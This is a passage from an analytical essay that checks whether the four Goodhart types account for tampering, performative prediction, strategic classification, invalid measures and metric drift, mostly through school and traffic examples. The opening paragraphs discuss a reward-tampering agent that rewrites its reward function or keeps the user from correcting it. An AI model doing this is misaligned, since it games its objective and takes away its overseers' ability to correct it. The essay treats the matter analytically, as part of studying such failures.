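*Fit by definition.* Tampering easily fits three of the original four types. It is causal if the regulator does it, adversarial if another agent does, and extremal if somebody selects a policy that already includes it. The exception is an agent that avoids the user to keep a reward function that wrongly favours rocks. Everitt and colleagues count this as tampering because the agent prevents the user from correcting the reward function. But U never tracked V in that world, so there was no relationship for optimization to break and there is no Goodhart effect to classify.

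Metric manipulation accounts for a teacher altering grades, and V → U ← W accounts for the school that divides its effort between teaching and tampering. Neither model fully captures a rewritten reward function, which also changes every later reward and therefore what the agent does next. For example, an agent that rewrites its reward function to reward collecting rocks will then spend its time collecting them. Everitt and colleagues need a separate copy of the reward function for each time step to model this, but the 2018 diagrams don't represent time.

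The reduction fails when judged by remedy, because neither of Garrabrant's remedies for causal Goodhart stops tampering. A ministry that samples widely enough will come across the tamperers and promote them. Checking the causal diagram may reveal that the answer sheets are vulnerable, but the ministry still has to protect them, and the protection needed depends on whether the threat is to the sheets or the mark scheme.

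## Measures and predictions that change what they measure

A performative measure changes the population it describes, so it can mislead even when the record of what happened is accurate, whereas tampering corrupts that record. If a ministry ranks schools and families move their children to the top ones, the next year's scores describe different pupils, even if nobody has altered an answer sheet.

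### Forecasts that cause their own outcomes

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting could not work, because a forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so make itself wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in reply that a forecast can come true even after everyone has read it (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*).

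Suppose 200 drivers are leaving a concert. A country road takes 20 minutes when it is empty and a tenth of a minute longer for each driver who uses it. If an app forecasts 20 minutes, all 200 drivers take the road. If it forecasts 40, none do, and the number falls steadily between those two forecasts. A forecast of p minutes then leads to a drive of 60 − p minutes. If the app forecasts 30 minutes, 100 drivers take the road and the drive takes 30 minutes, so the forecast is correct. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that a self-consistent forecast like this exists whenever the outcome stays within fixed bounds and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps.

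They didn't show that anyone will find it. For example, if an app always republished the last observed time, its published time would swing between 20 and 40 minutes forever.

### Stable rules and optimal rules

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a general theory of such feedback for machine learning. Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in a prediction rule. Deploying the rule induces a distribution of data, D(θ), which covers both the people the rule sees and what happens to them. The same rule always induces the same distribution. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) gives the cost of using rule θ on a data point z, and the *performative risk* of a rule is its average loss on the data that it induces:

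PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) for z drawn from D(θ)

A rule is *performatively stable* if no other rule would do better on the data that the first rule induces. It is *performatively optimal* if no other rule has a lower performative risk, which is a rule's risk on the data it induces itself. Data from the rule in force is enough to recognize a stable rule, but recognizing an optimal one requires knowing what would have happened under all the others. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable rules to echo chambers, where nothing people hear challenges what they already believe.

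The usual way to cope with changing data is retraining, which means fitting the best rule to the latest data, deploying it, collecting new data and starting again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this settles on a single stable rule if ε < γ/β, where

- ε limits how far the data move when the rule does, so that changing θ by one unit shifts the data by at most ε units;
- γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upward as θ changes;
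- β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as θ or the data change.

Each round then multiplies the remaining distance to the stable rule by at most εβ/γ. If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. Responses can also be so abrupt that no stable rule exists. In one example, the outcome is 1 if θ is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0.

For a case that does settle, suppose that outcomes y have a mean of 10 + 0.25θ and that the loss is θ²/2 − θy. On data from a deployed rule φ, the best choice of θ is 10 + 0.25φ. Here ε is 0.25 and both γ and β are 1, so the condition holds. The performative risk works out as θ²/4 − 10θ, and lower is better. (The example is illustrative.)

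| Rule | θ | Mean outcome it induces | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| First retraining | 10 | 12.5 | −75 |
| Second retraining | 12.5 | 13.1 | −85.9 |
| Third retraining | 13.1 | 13.3 | −88.2 |
| Stable rule | 13.3 | 13.3 | −88.9 |
| Optimal rule | 20 | 15 | −100 |

Retraining stops at 13.3 because θ = 20 looks much worse on the data from that rule, with a loss of −66.7. The data can't show that deploying 20 would raise the outcomes to 15.

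The loss can be written as ½(θ − y)² − ½y², where the first term penalizes errors and the second rewards high outcomes. The missing 11.1 arises because the second term doesn't affect retraining, since no choice of θ changes outcomes already in the data. For a user who only wants accurate predictions, retraining would go through the same steps and end at the best possible rule. So whether the stable rule counts as a failure depends on what the user wants, which can't be inferred from the sequence of retrainings.

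Retraining can also make things steadily worse. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, give a family of examples in which the stable rule has the highest performative risk of all. Keep the loss above, but let the mean outcome be 0.75θ and restrict θ to values between −10 and 10. On the data from θ = 10, moving to 7.5 appears to improve the loss from −25 to −28.1. Once deployed, the new rule has a loss of −14.1. Further rounds lead to θ = 0, where the loss is 0 and no permitted rule does worse. The influence of 0.75 is still weak enough for Perdomo and colleagues' condition to guarantee convergence. (The construction is Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic's and the numbers are illustrative.)

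### The windmills and the case for a causal reading

Defenders of the four types can say that the 2018 paper already includes a performative failure, because Manheim and Garrabrant describe a developer whose windmills slow the wind and classify this as causal Goodhart.

Suppose a windmill on an empty site produces electricity worth 10 a year and costs 4, and each windmill lowers the output of every windmill there by 0.1. A survey of the empty site promises a profit of 6 per windmill. With n windmills, the real profit is n(6 − 0.1n). A developer who keeps building as long as the latest wind readings show windmills covering their costs will stop at 60, where the total profit is zero. Thirty would have earned 90. In Perdomo and colleagues' terms, 60 is stable and 30 is optimal. (The numbers are illustrative.)

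Even a developer who knows all this and builds 30 windmills breaks the relationship found in the survey, because each windmill now produces 7 instead of 10. Manheim's 2018 post, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, calls causal Goodhart "always a mistake of understanding". That describes the developer who ends up with 60 windmills but not the one who chooses 30.

The example also suggests how to find a proxy and a goal in performative prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk of a new rule into two parts. One is its loss on the current data, which a user can reduce by *learning*. The other is the change in loss because the new rule moves the data, which they call *steering*. If the stable rule of 13.3 is in force and the user considers 20, the two parts are −66.7 and −33.3, which add up to −100. Although Hardt and Mendler-Dünner don't use these terms, we can treat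 the loss on the current data as the proxy U and the performative risk as the goal V, reversing the signs so that higher is better. U is then highest at 13.3 and V at 20, and they differ because deploying a rule changes the data.

Researchers in the field often describe that change as an intervention. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that readers who know causal inference think of D(θ) as the distribution that results from setting the rule's parameters to θ. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) expresses both performative risk and stability in the notation for interventions. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) studies agents who report to a principal. It gives a formula for how their behaviour shifts with the rule for evaluating them, and calls it "a quantitative instance of causal Goodhart".

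Garrabrant's test for causal failure supports the same conclusion. The test is whether the failure disappears when one samples instead of intervening. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public forecasts from private ones, which have no effect on events. If the app's owner keeps the forecast of 20 minutes private, the country road stays empty and the forecast is correct.

### Objections to the causal reading

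The most obvious objection is that the loss may be exactly what the user wants, so there is no gap between proxy and goal. The split into learning and steering partly answers this, because a user who fits a rule to old data is optimizing a proxy even if the loss function is perfect. But this applies only to users who retrain without anticipating how the population will respond. Someone who minimizes performative risk directly no longer uses that proxy but still changes the population.

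Performative risk is also probably not always the goal. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a binary outcome and squared error. In a version about schools, with illustrative numbers, half the pupils are strong and half are weak. The ministry's rule forecasts that strong pupils will graduate with probability 0.5 + θ and weak ones with probability 0.5 − θ. Their real chances are 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ, which depend on θ because teachers and pupils react to the forecast.

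| Rule | Forecast for strong pupils | Real chance | Forecast for weak pupils | Real chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable (θ = 0.25) | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal (θ = 0.33) | 83% | 77% | 17% | 23% | 0.183 |

The optimal rule exaggerates in both directions. It has a smaller error because it makes pupils' futures more predictable, partly by lowering weak pupils' chances. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) likewise finds that minimizing performative risk can select more biased estimators or push the mean outcome toward an extreme. A ministry that wants more pupils to graduate should regard performative risk as another proxy.

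Accuracy isn't a safe substitute either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can match the outcomes it induces, in a demanding statistical sense, while having the highest possible performative risk. Sometimes people also want a forecast to turn out wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) discusses American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and then help them. If the help works, those predictions turn out to be wrong.

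Kehrenberg and colleagues also deny that performative prediction is "merely a re-packaging of Goodhart's Law", because the environment can change without anyone deliberately manipulating a measure. The drivers who crowd the country road, for example, only want to get home. This is a good reason not to treat every performative failure as gaming, but it isn't a reason to exclude these failures from the causal type. Manheim and Garrabrant require that the regulator's action cause the collapse, and don't say whether the regulator or anyone else must intend it.

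A more serious difficulty is that performative failures often develop over many rounds. The causal type can explain why a forecast of 20 minutes produces a 40-minute drive, but not why the forecasts alternate or whether they will ever settle. Much of the literature is about those two questions.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when a model's influence is strong. He assumes that the average outcome is the sum of a stable signal, which the model can't affect, and the model's own prediction multiplied by the strength of its influence. In the concert example, the signal is 60 and the strength is −1. Two rounds of retraining are enough to recover both. The app's forecasts run 20, 40, 20. Dividing the second change by the first gives the strength, −20/20 = −1. The signal is then 40 + 20 = 60, and the self-consistent forecast is 60/(1 + 1) = 30. The app can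 then publish 30, which retraining alone would never have reached.

Hardt also proves that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining converge when the influence is very strong. If the outcome is 10 plus twice the prediction, plain retraining from zero gives 10, 30, 70 and so on without limit. Dividing each new prediction by 4, which is what a suitable penalty does, gives 2.5, 3.75, 4.4 and eventually 5. But a prediction of 5 produces an outcome of 20. The penalized model therefore preserves the relative sizes of the signals for different items and gets their absolute levels wrong. That is fine for ranking videos but useless for forecasting how long people will watch them. (The numbers are illustrative.)

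Even the ranking is safe only if the influence is the same for every item. Suppose a platform uses predicted watch time as a proxy for a video's quality, and one video has a stable signal of 10 and an influence of 0.2, while another has 9 and 0.5. Retraining settles at 10/(1 − 0.2) = 12.5 for the first video and 9/(1 − 0.5) = 18 for the second. The worse video finishes well ahead because the platform's promotion affects it more. Here there is a definite proxy, a definite goal and a relationship that deployment has broken, so the causal label fits well. (Hardt's equations allow such reversals, but the videos' numbers are illustrative.)

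### When people respond to the rule

Unlike the drivers in the concert example, who care only how long the drive takes, loan applicants care what a bank's model predicts about them. *Strategic Classification* (2015), which gave the study of such cases its name, models them as a game in which one party publishes a classifier and the other adapts to it. That work treats gaming as a consequence of Goodhart's law, and the obvious label for such gaming is adversarial.

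Perdomo and colleagues show that strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction, so a single framework covers both drivers who mean no harm and applicants who game the bank. In the bank's case, D(θ) is the distribution after every applicant has made the most profitable change to their own data, and the bank's best strategy in the game is the performatively optimal rule. In their credit-scoring simulation, applicants alter features such as their number of open credit lines at a quadratic cost, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, but these changes don't affect whether they would default.

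*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) provides the best evidence on whether causal and adversarial failures can be separated. It treats each person's response to a rule as an intervention in a causal diagram. The response is *gaming* if it changes the prediction without improving the outcome of interest, and *improvement* if it improves that outcome as well. Predicting which will happen requires a causal model of what each action would affect and an agent model of what the person must give up to take each action.

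In their example, X causes Y and Y causes Z, with some noise at each step. In a school, X could be study, Y knowledge and Z the test score. The ministry rewards only the score, which has no effect on knowledge. One might expect pupils to respond purely by gaming, but the result depends on their costs:

| Cost of combining study with exam technique | Change in study | Change in score | Change in knowledge |
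|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper together than separately | +0.75 | +1.25 | +0.75 |
| Neither helps nor hinders the other | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| More expensive together | −0.75 | +1.25 | −0.75 |

The school example is illustrative, but its numbers follow from Miller, Milli and Hardt's formula. Every row has the same causal diagram and the same reward. In the first row, the pupils respond strategically and learn more, so the ministry has no reason to call them adversaries. In the last row, the reward leads them to study less than they would have without it.

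Miller, Milli and Hardt also prove that designing incentives for improvement requires causal knowledge. Suppose a procedure could always find a rule that improves a chosen outcome whenever such a rule exists. To learn whether study causes knowledge or knowledge causes study, one could use the procedure to look for a rule that improves knowledge when pupils can freely change how much they study but can't change anything else. If it finds one, study causes knowledge. If none exists, knowledge causes study. Repeating this test for each causal link would reveal the direction of all of them, which observational data alone generally can't do. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect, and it doesn't imply that good incentives are impossible to design.

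The causal and adversarial labels therefore describe two parts of the same analysis. The causal model describes how a response affects U and V, and the agent model explains why somebody would choose that response. Classifying a failure as only one type is misleading when we need both models to predict whether it will occur.

Modelling everybody as a calculating opponent can also be a mistake. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review work on the standard assumption that people respond perfectly rationally. Under this assumption, behaviour jumps abruptly at a rule's threshold, and there may be no stable rule if even a fraction of people don't act strategically. The optimal rules under this assumption also place an unnecessarily heavy burden on the people being judged. Perdomo and colleagues avoid the assumption by limiting how far the data can move, without asking why people move.

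### The Lucas critique

In 1976 Robert Lucas made a similar argument about economic policy. As *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) summarizes it, interventions change how people behave, so a model fitted to observational data is likely to be invalid when economists use it to simulate an intervention.

Suppose households have always spent 30 cents of each dollar they received in occasional tax rebates. A government makes the rebate annual and forecasts 30 cents of extra spending per dollar, but households that now count on the money every year may spend nearly all of it. The estimate was correct for the old policy and fails here because the new policy changes how households decide. The government could still have relied on it for one more surprise rebate. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) draws this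 distinction. Whether the critique applies depends on whether people see a policy as a disturbance within a stable regime or as a change that alters their own decision rules.

Economists often mention Goodhart and Lucas together. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) cites both as precursors of its work on people who manipulate algorithms, and Manheim and Garrabrant list the Lucas critique among the formulations closely related to Goodhart's law. But the government in the example wants spending, measures spending, and is wrong about how much a rebate will produce, so it isn't pushing up a proxy. The mistake is causal in the ordinary sense, but calling it causal Goodhart requires treating the forecast as the proxy. One can do that, as with the loss on old data, but then every forecast of a policy's effects is a proxy, and the causal type includes most of the ways a policy can have unexpected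 effects.

### How far performativity reduces

Performativity fits the causal definition when somebody relies on a measure and deploying it breaks its relationship with the goal. The windmills, the watch times and the ministry's ranking all qualify. The ranking also meets the adversarial definition, since the families have goals of their own, though none of them gains from making the scores misleading. The causal definition doesn't cover a successful early-warning system, because nothing has failed, or a user who minimizes performative risk directly and has no other goal.

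Manheim and Garrabrant's models fit these cases poorly. Their causal diagrams have no arrow from the measure back to the population and no way to represent successive rounds, so they can't show whether a feedback loop settles or oscillates forever. Their paper describes the windmills in words but gives no model in which the wind differs before and after construction. Including the deployed rule in the state does make D(θ) a fixed function, but it doesn't supply the analysis of stability and convergence.

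The reduction succeeds much better here than it did for tampering when failures are classified by remedy. Garrabrant advises checking the causal structure before intervening, which here means finding out how the population responds to a rule. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic propose estimating D(θ) first and then choosing the rule that does best according to the estimate. In the worked example, the user can infer a signal of 10 and an influence of 0.25 from the first two retrainings, and then calculate that 20 is optimal. Optimizing less hard, the usual remedy for extremal failure, would help the windmill developer but not this user, who has to move further from the starting point than retraining would lead them to.

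Learning how people respond is also difficult. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner stress that the user needs a record of past predictions, preferably with some randomness in them, to separate a prediction's effect from whatever prompted it. A pilot study may also mislead. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a worst case in which people in the sample behave as the model predicts while the wider population does the opposite. The response can also be hard to separate from change that would have happened anyway, so *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) models both together.

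Reducing the forecaster's reach is a remedy with no counterpart in Garrabrant's advice. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review *performative power*, a measure of how far a firm can shift its users' behaviour, and show that under certain conditions it limits how much the firm can gain by steering them. If only 20 of the 200 drivers used the app and the others stayed on the main road, a forecast of 20 minutes would be wrong by at most two minutes.

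## Proxies that fail without being optimized: invalid measures and drift

The concert app's forecast of 20 minutes is wrong because drivers act on it. A measure can also mislead before anyone acts on it, or go out of date while nobody is pursuing it. The scope condition excludes these failures because optimization didn't cause them. But a useless exam is a problem for a ministry whatever the cause, and a list of failures will look more complete if the ones that don't fit can be ruled out.

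### Three ways for a test to be invalid

In psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational testing, *validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support "the intended interpretation of test scores for specific uses". *Proxy failure and poor measurement practices in psychological science* (Higgins, Gillett and colleagues, 2024) quotes this definition from the American testing standards. A test is therefore valid or invalid for a particular purpose. A history exam might be a sound way to decide which pupils can take an advanced course, but a poor way to decide which teachers deserve a bonus.

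Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, sets a stricter standard for validity by requiring a causal relationship. In one of his examples, a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and announces that part of the grade will depend on how many questions each student asks. The students are then likely to ask questions that get in the way of learning. Counting questions was a reasonable way to spot good learners until the teacher rewarded students for asking them. Whether the measure was invalid from the start depends on the standard used.

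The clearest case of an invalid proxy is a test unrelated to the goal, V, such as one that rewards only familiarity with the layout of the exam paper. Expected V is then the same at every score, so a ministry that picks the top 1% of schools by score does no better than one that picks at random. There is no relationship between score and goal for optimization to break.

Such a test lies at the end of a continuum. High school grades, for example, depend on how easy a student's classes were as well as on ability. This is what Manheim and Garrabrant call an "ignored additional cause", and it worsens regressional Goodhart if it looks like ordinary noise. In the all-normal model, where V has a variance of 1, the effect of such causes is easy to calculate:

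| Variance of everything in the score except V | Expected V as a share of the score | Correlation of U and V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 0.32 |
| 99 | 1/100 | 0.10 |

Every row qualifies as regressional Goodhart, but a test with a correlation of exactly zero doesn't, even though the ministry would hardly notice the difference between 0.10 and zero. (The numbers are illustrative.)

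Optimizing for a test can also do harm when its scores don't correlate with learning. If every school moves two of its ten teaching hours to practising the test's layout, and every hour of teaching is equally useful, pupils learn a fifth less, while the correlation stays at zero. Optimization caused the loss, but no statistical relationship collapsed, so the 2018 definition excludes this failure as well as failures with other causes.

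In another case, the test seems to track learning only because the ministry checked it on too few schools. Some writers call a measure that correlates with the goal but has no causal connection to it a disconnected proxy. Suppose the ministry tries out 20 candidate tests in ten schools, and none of the tests has anything to do with learning. The chance that at least one of them shows a correlation above 0.5 is about 77%. With 100 schools, it would be practically zero. (The figures assume normally distributed scores.)

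Manheim and Garrabrant mention too few observations as a source of model insufficiency, a sub-case of extremal Goodhart. But their definition of model insufficiency requires the learned relationship to be roughly accurate in the region where the regulator observed it. A chance correlation disappears as soon as the ministry looks at ten more ordinary schools, so it can fail without anyone reaching extreme scores.

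A better fit is regressional Goodhart, applied to the choice of test instead of the choice of school. Across all the tests that a ministry might consider, the correlation in a sample is a real but noisy sign of a good test. Picking the test with the highest correlation therefore also selects for luck. On this view optimization did cause the failure, but it happened when the ministry chose its test, before it had judged a single school. (None of the authors above makes this argument.)

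The last case is a real correlation that arises from a common cause. Suppose family income raises both learning and test scores, but learning has no effect on the scores. Let income have a variance of 1, and let learning and scores each equal income plus an independent disturbance with a variance of 0.25. Learning and scores then have a correlation of 0.8, and a ministry that selects schools with high scores will get schools where pupils know more.

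Suppose the ministry tries to be fair by comparing only schools with similar family incomes. Within each group, the correlation is zero. Manheim and Garrabrant call this an "ignored shared cause" and say that selecting a fixed value of the cause "resembles extremal Goodhart, since the regime changed". If the ministry instead coaches pupils to raise their scores, the failure is causal.

The four types therefore cover this test once the ministry uses it in either of these ways. The test tracked learning before then, so it is an invalid proxy only by Manheim's causal standard. The ministry couldn't have found the problem from data on scores and learning alone, because a test that measures learning with some noise can produce the same correlation.

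### Poor measurement in psychology

In a commentary on John and colleagues' account of proxy failure, Higgins and colleagues argue that psychologists routinely accept tests as valid without enough evidence, including tests used to diagnose and treat depression.

Their main example is the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, a widely used measure of social cognitive ability. Researchers nearly always add up its 36 items into a single score, which makes sense if the items measure one ability. But studies of several language versions found that the answers fit a one-ability model poorly. In a meta-analysis, about half of the estimates of how consistently the items agree with one another fell below the level that psychologists conventionally accept. Researchers still compare total scores between populations and conclude which has more of the ability.

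Higgins and colleagues blame a trade-off between *legibility* (how easily people can read and use a measure) and *fidelity* (how well it represents what they care about). Researchers tend to keep evidence of validity that is easy to report, such as a correlation with another test, and drop evidence that requires a theory of what the test is supposed to measure. Higgins and colleagues call this "proxy pruning". For example, some researchers prefer measures of well-being that correlate more strongly with income, governance and freedom, but it isn't clear why a stronger correlation makes a measure better until somebody decides what "well-being" means.

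Higgins and colleagues suggest that validity suffers because test scores become targets and researchers stop asking what the scores represent. Their evidence shows that the measurement is poor, but it doesn't show that targeting caused this, since they don't compare tests before and after the scores became targets. The Eyes Test might have had the same weaknesses even if its scores had never become a target.

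In their reply, John and colleagues distinguish two kinds of proxy failure. The failure is *closed* when a proxy becomes worse because people optimize for it, and *open* when the proxy is poor for reasons outside the optimization. They acknowledge that their original definition of proxy failure covered only the closed kind, and they widened it because several commentators had used the term for both.

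They first class the psychology example as open, because the underlying traits are hard to observe and psychologists' efforts to understand them don't cause the tests to fail. Then they reclassify it as closed by changing the goal. If the goal is to communicate valid findings, competition for journal space favours simple scores over careful ones, so optimization does cause the failure. The tests are the same in both descriptions, so the verdict depends on whose optimization one examines, as it did with the ministry's 20 candidate tests.

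John and colleagues consider the distinction essential because the two kinds of failure can call for opposite responses. Relying more on the proxy may help with an open failure but tends to worsen a closed one. For example, another commentator, Szocik, criticized quotas for women and racial minorities, partly because quotas in some Western institutions do nothing for millions of women elsewhere. John and colleagues reply that this is a reason to apply quotas more widely. By contrast, if the quotas provoked a backlash, that would be a closed failure, and stricter quotas might make it worse.

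Their advice about open failure is too optimistic for a test with no relationship to the goal. Selecting harder still raises expected V a little if the correlation is 0.1, but if it is zero, relying more on the test gains nothing and may divert effort from teaching.

### Three kinds of drift

A proxy that once worked can stop working because the world changes, because the metric comes to refer to something else, or because the goal changes. In each case, optimization may or may not be the cause. (The examples in the table are illustrative.)

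| What changes | Without optimization | Because of optimization |
|---|---|---|
| The world | More pupils arrive who know the subject but are still learning the language of the exam. | Ambitious families move their children to the top-ranked schools. |
| What the metric refers to | The exam board replaces algebra with statistics because universities ask for it. | The board drops the hardest topics so that results appear to improve. |
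| The goal | A new government cares more about civic judgement than mathematics. | After years of league tables, officials come to mean "high scores" by "good education". |

The scope condition excludes everything in the middle column. In the last column, the first two failures can be causal or adversarial, depending on who acted. The third is goal displacement, which the 2018 definition doesn't count as a failure. Manheim discusses a similar confusion, "strategy surrogation", in which managers forget their measures are imperfect and treat them as the goals.

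Changes in what a metric refers to can be hard to notice because its name and scale stay the same. In psychology, a test has *measurement invariance* over time if people with the same level of a trait can expect the same score whenever they take it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Measurement Matters* criticizes researchers for often ignoring that depression scales lack this property. If a patient's score on such a scale falls from 20 to 15, the patient may be less depressed, or the relationship between the patient's answers and the depression may have changed.

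Machine-learning researchers use *concept drift* for any change over time in the process that generates their data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) divides these changes into exogenous ones, such as an ageing population, and endogenous ones, caused by deploying a model. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) makes the same distinction between "intrinsic" and "performative" drift, and notes that a system can have both at once. It treats performative drift as a special case of a wider problem in which the source of the change doesn't necessarily matter. Researchers in this field therefore recognize the scope condition's boundary but study the failures on both sides of it.

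John and colleagues make the boundary look even less sharp. They expect even random change in a complex environment to make proxy and goal diverge. Optimization adds a bias toward environments where they do. For example, a random change in Hanoi might have made rat tails a worse measure of progress against the rats, but the bounty on tails gave people a reason to look for such a change, and they started breeding rats.

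### Manheim's three metric failures

Manheim, who helped to develop the four types, uses a different list in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*. He says that well-publicized failures of measurement occur in three situations:

- The measure isn't aligned well enough with the true goal.
- The system promotes cheating.
- People keep applying a measure that used to be useful, even though underlying changes have made it irrelevant.

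Cheating corresponds to adversarial Goodhart. Poor alignment is broader than any one of the four types, because it includes both the noise of regressional Goodhart and measures that were wrong from the start. Manheim's example is dietary fat, which people used as a measure of an unhealthy diet because it was easy to understand. It combines trans fats, which are harmful, with polyunsaturated fats, which seem to be beneficial. A person could therefore eat more healthily without changing their total fat intake, so total fat was a poor measure whether or not anyone was trying to reduce it.

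The outdated measure doesn't fit any of the four types unless optimization caused the underlying changes, which Manheim doesn't require. This suggests that even someone who accepts the four types needs a longer list of possible failures when designing a metric. It doesn't show that the four types are incomplete, because Manheim was listing failures of measurement in general. In the same paper, he says that imperfect correlation and incoherent goals "lead to" Goodhart's and Campbell's failures, so he treats a poor measure as a cause of Goodhart effects, not as an additional type.

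Manheim's remedies support keeping drift and invalidity separate from gaming. He recommends regular checkpoints and reviews because metrics tend to go wrong as systems and behaviour change. He suggests countering gaming by keeping the metric secret, randomizing parts of it or choosing some of its details after people have acted, none of which would fix a test that never measured learning.

Some remedies for gaming could even increase drift. Manheim observes that secrecy works better if the ministry uses a metric once and then replaces it, as exam boards do when they write new questions every year. But each new paper may measure something slightly different from the last, so a score of 70 becomes harder to compare across years. (Manheim doesn't draw this connection.)

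### The same drop in correlation from two causes

It is hard to decide whether optimization caused a failure. Suppose, for example, that scores follow the all-normal model, U = V + X, with a correlation of 0.71. A year later the correlation has fallen to 0.5, for one of two reasons.

In the first version, the exam board introduces a new syllabus, and schools that already happened to teach some of the new material gain an advantage. In the second, the syllabus stays the same but the ministry starts to reward high scores, and some schools coach their pupils much more than others. Suppose the advantage in each version is normally distributed with variance 2 and independent of V and X. In both versions, the variance of U rises from 2 to 4 and its correlation with V falls to 1/√4 = 0.5. If the average score also changes by the same amount, U and V have the same joint distribution in both versions.

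The ministry, which sees only the scores, can't tell the two versions apart. Neither could somebody who knew precisely how much every pupil had learned. For forecasting, this doesn't matter, because a school that scores 4 above the average now has an expected V of 1 instead of 2 in either version. But the ministry can't decide what to do about the decline without knowing its cause. The table gives the correlation between scores and learning under several tests and policies. (All the numbers are illustrative.)

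| Situation | New syllabus | Teaching to the test |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils sit the current exam | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same pupils sit an old paper | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Pupils sit the current exam in a region with no rewards | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| The ministry ends the rewards and coaching stops | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| The ministry raises the rewards and the variance from coaching doubles | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The second row assumes that coaching also helps with old papers and that schools haven't yet changed what they teach to suit the new syllabus. The last row's entry in the syllabus column assumes that higher rewards still don't lead anyone to coach.

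*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) gives more reason for optimism about diagnosing drift from data. It classifies drift by causal origin and finds that different origins produce different patterns. For instance, a change in the target can make a model less accurate without changing the distribution of its inputs. A change in a confounder, a common cause of two variables, can alter the association between them without changing the causal effects.

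Such patterns could help the ministry if it had more data, such as the marks for each question. A decline confined to the new topics would then point to the syllabus. But a pattern that shows which part of the process changed doesn't always show why. In both versions of the exam example, something unrelated to learning starts to influence scores. To find out whether the rewards caused this, the ministry needs a comparison like those in the table, or a record of what the board and the schools did.

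The two causes can also occur together. If the syllabus and the coaching each add a variance of 1, the correlation falls from 0.71 to 0.58 where the ministry doesn't pay rewards and to 0.5 where it does. Optimization then causes part of the larger decline, but the scope condition doesn't specify how large that part has to be.

### Whether the boundary is fair

Invalid measures and unprompted drift arguably fall outside the subject, because Goodhart wrote about regularities that collapse when somebody puts pressure on them. If every bad measure counted, the law would amount to little more than the claim that measures sometimes fail. Researchers in psychometrics and concept drift already study the excluded failures and have their own remedies for them. Optimizing less hard doesn't make a worthless test informative or make a test written for an old syllabus match the new one.

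The opposing argument is that the definition of a Goodhart failure protects the list from counterexamples. The 2018 paper counts some mistakes made before any optimization, such as relying on too few observations or overlooking a common cause, but only if selection then leads to a regressional or extremal failure. So the paper's success in fitting every Goodhart effect it covers into one of the four types is less impressive than it appears. The schools that have students practise the layout of a worthless test are a particularly awkward case, since optimization did cause the harm.

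There is little evidence that anyone drew the boundary to protect a claim of completeness. Garrabrant made no such claim, having already accepted a similar limit in 2017 and left his list open. Requiring that optimization be the cause is also useful, because the ministry can use it to judge whether easing the pressure could help. Requiring that the proxy and the goal were related beforehand is harder to defend. It excludes the worthless test, where easing the pressure would also help because schools would go back to teaching.

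Either reading can mislead a practitioner who relies on it alone. An official who treats the four types as a checklist for every failure may never ask whether the exam measured learning, or when anyone last checked. If the exam board changes the syllabus and the correlation between scores and learning falls, that official is likely to suspect the schools of gaming and may punish teachers for the board's decision.

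An official who puts every failing measure in one category has the opposite problem. The usual response is to revise the measure and check it against fresh data, but if coaching caused the decline, schools will start coaching for the revised exam as soon as they have seen a few papers. The official could instead cut the rewards after every decline, but if a change of syllabus was the cause, the correlation would stay at 0.5 and schools would lose a harmless incentive.

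## Combining several metrics into one target

An education ministry that no longer trusts its exam may add attendance and graduation rates to the exam score, then rank schools by the total. Manheim and Garrabrant model only a single metric, and they say in a footnote that cases with several metrics follow "similar dynamics".

A simple argument supports the footnote. A weighted total gives each state one number, so the total is a proxy. The four definitions therefore apply to it just as they apply to a single exam. But this doesn't show that a total fails at the same point as its components, or that the same remedies work.

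### How a total differs from its components

Combining metrics can reduce noise. In the all-normal model, a single test has a correlation of 0.71 with learning. If the ministry averages four such tests with independent errors, the noise variance falls from 1 to 1/4 and the correlation rises to 0.89. (The numbers are illustrative.) In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that reducing variance this way might be key to alleviating Goodhart's law, but they leave it for future work. The benefit depends on the errors differing between tests. If the only error in all four tests is that they reward the same exam technique to the same degree, the correlation stays at 0.71.

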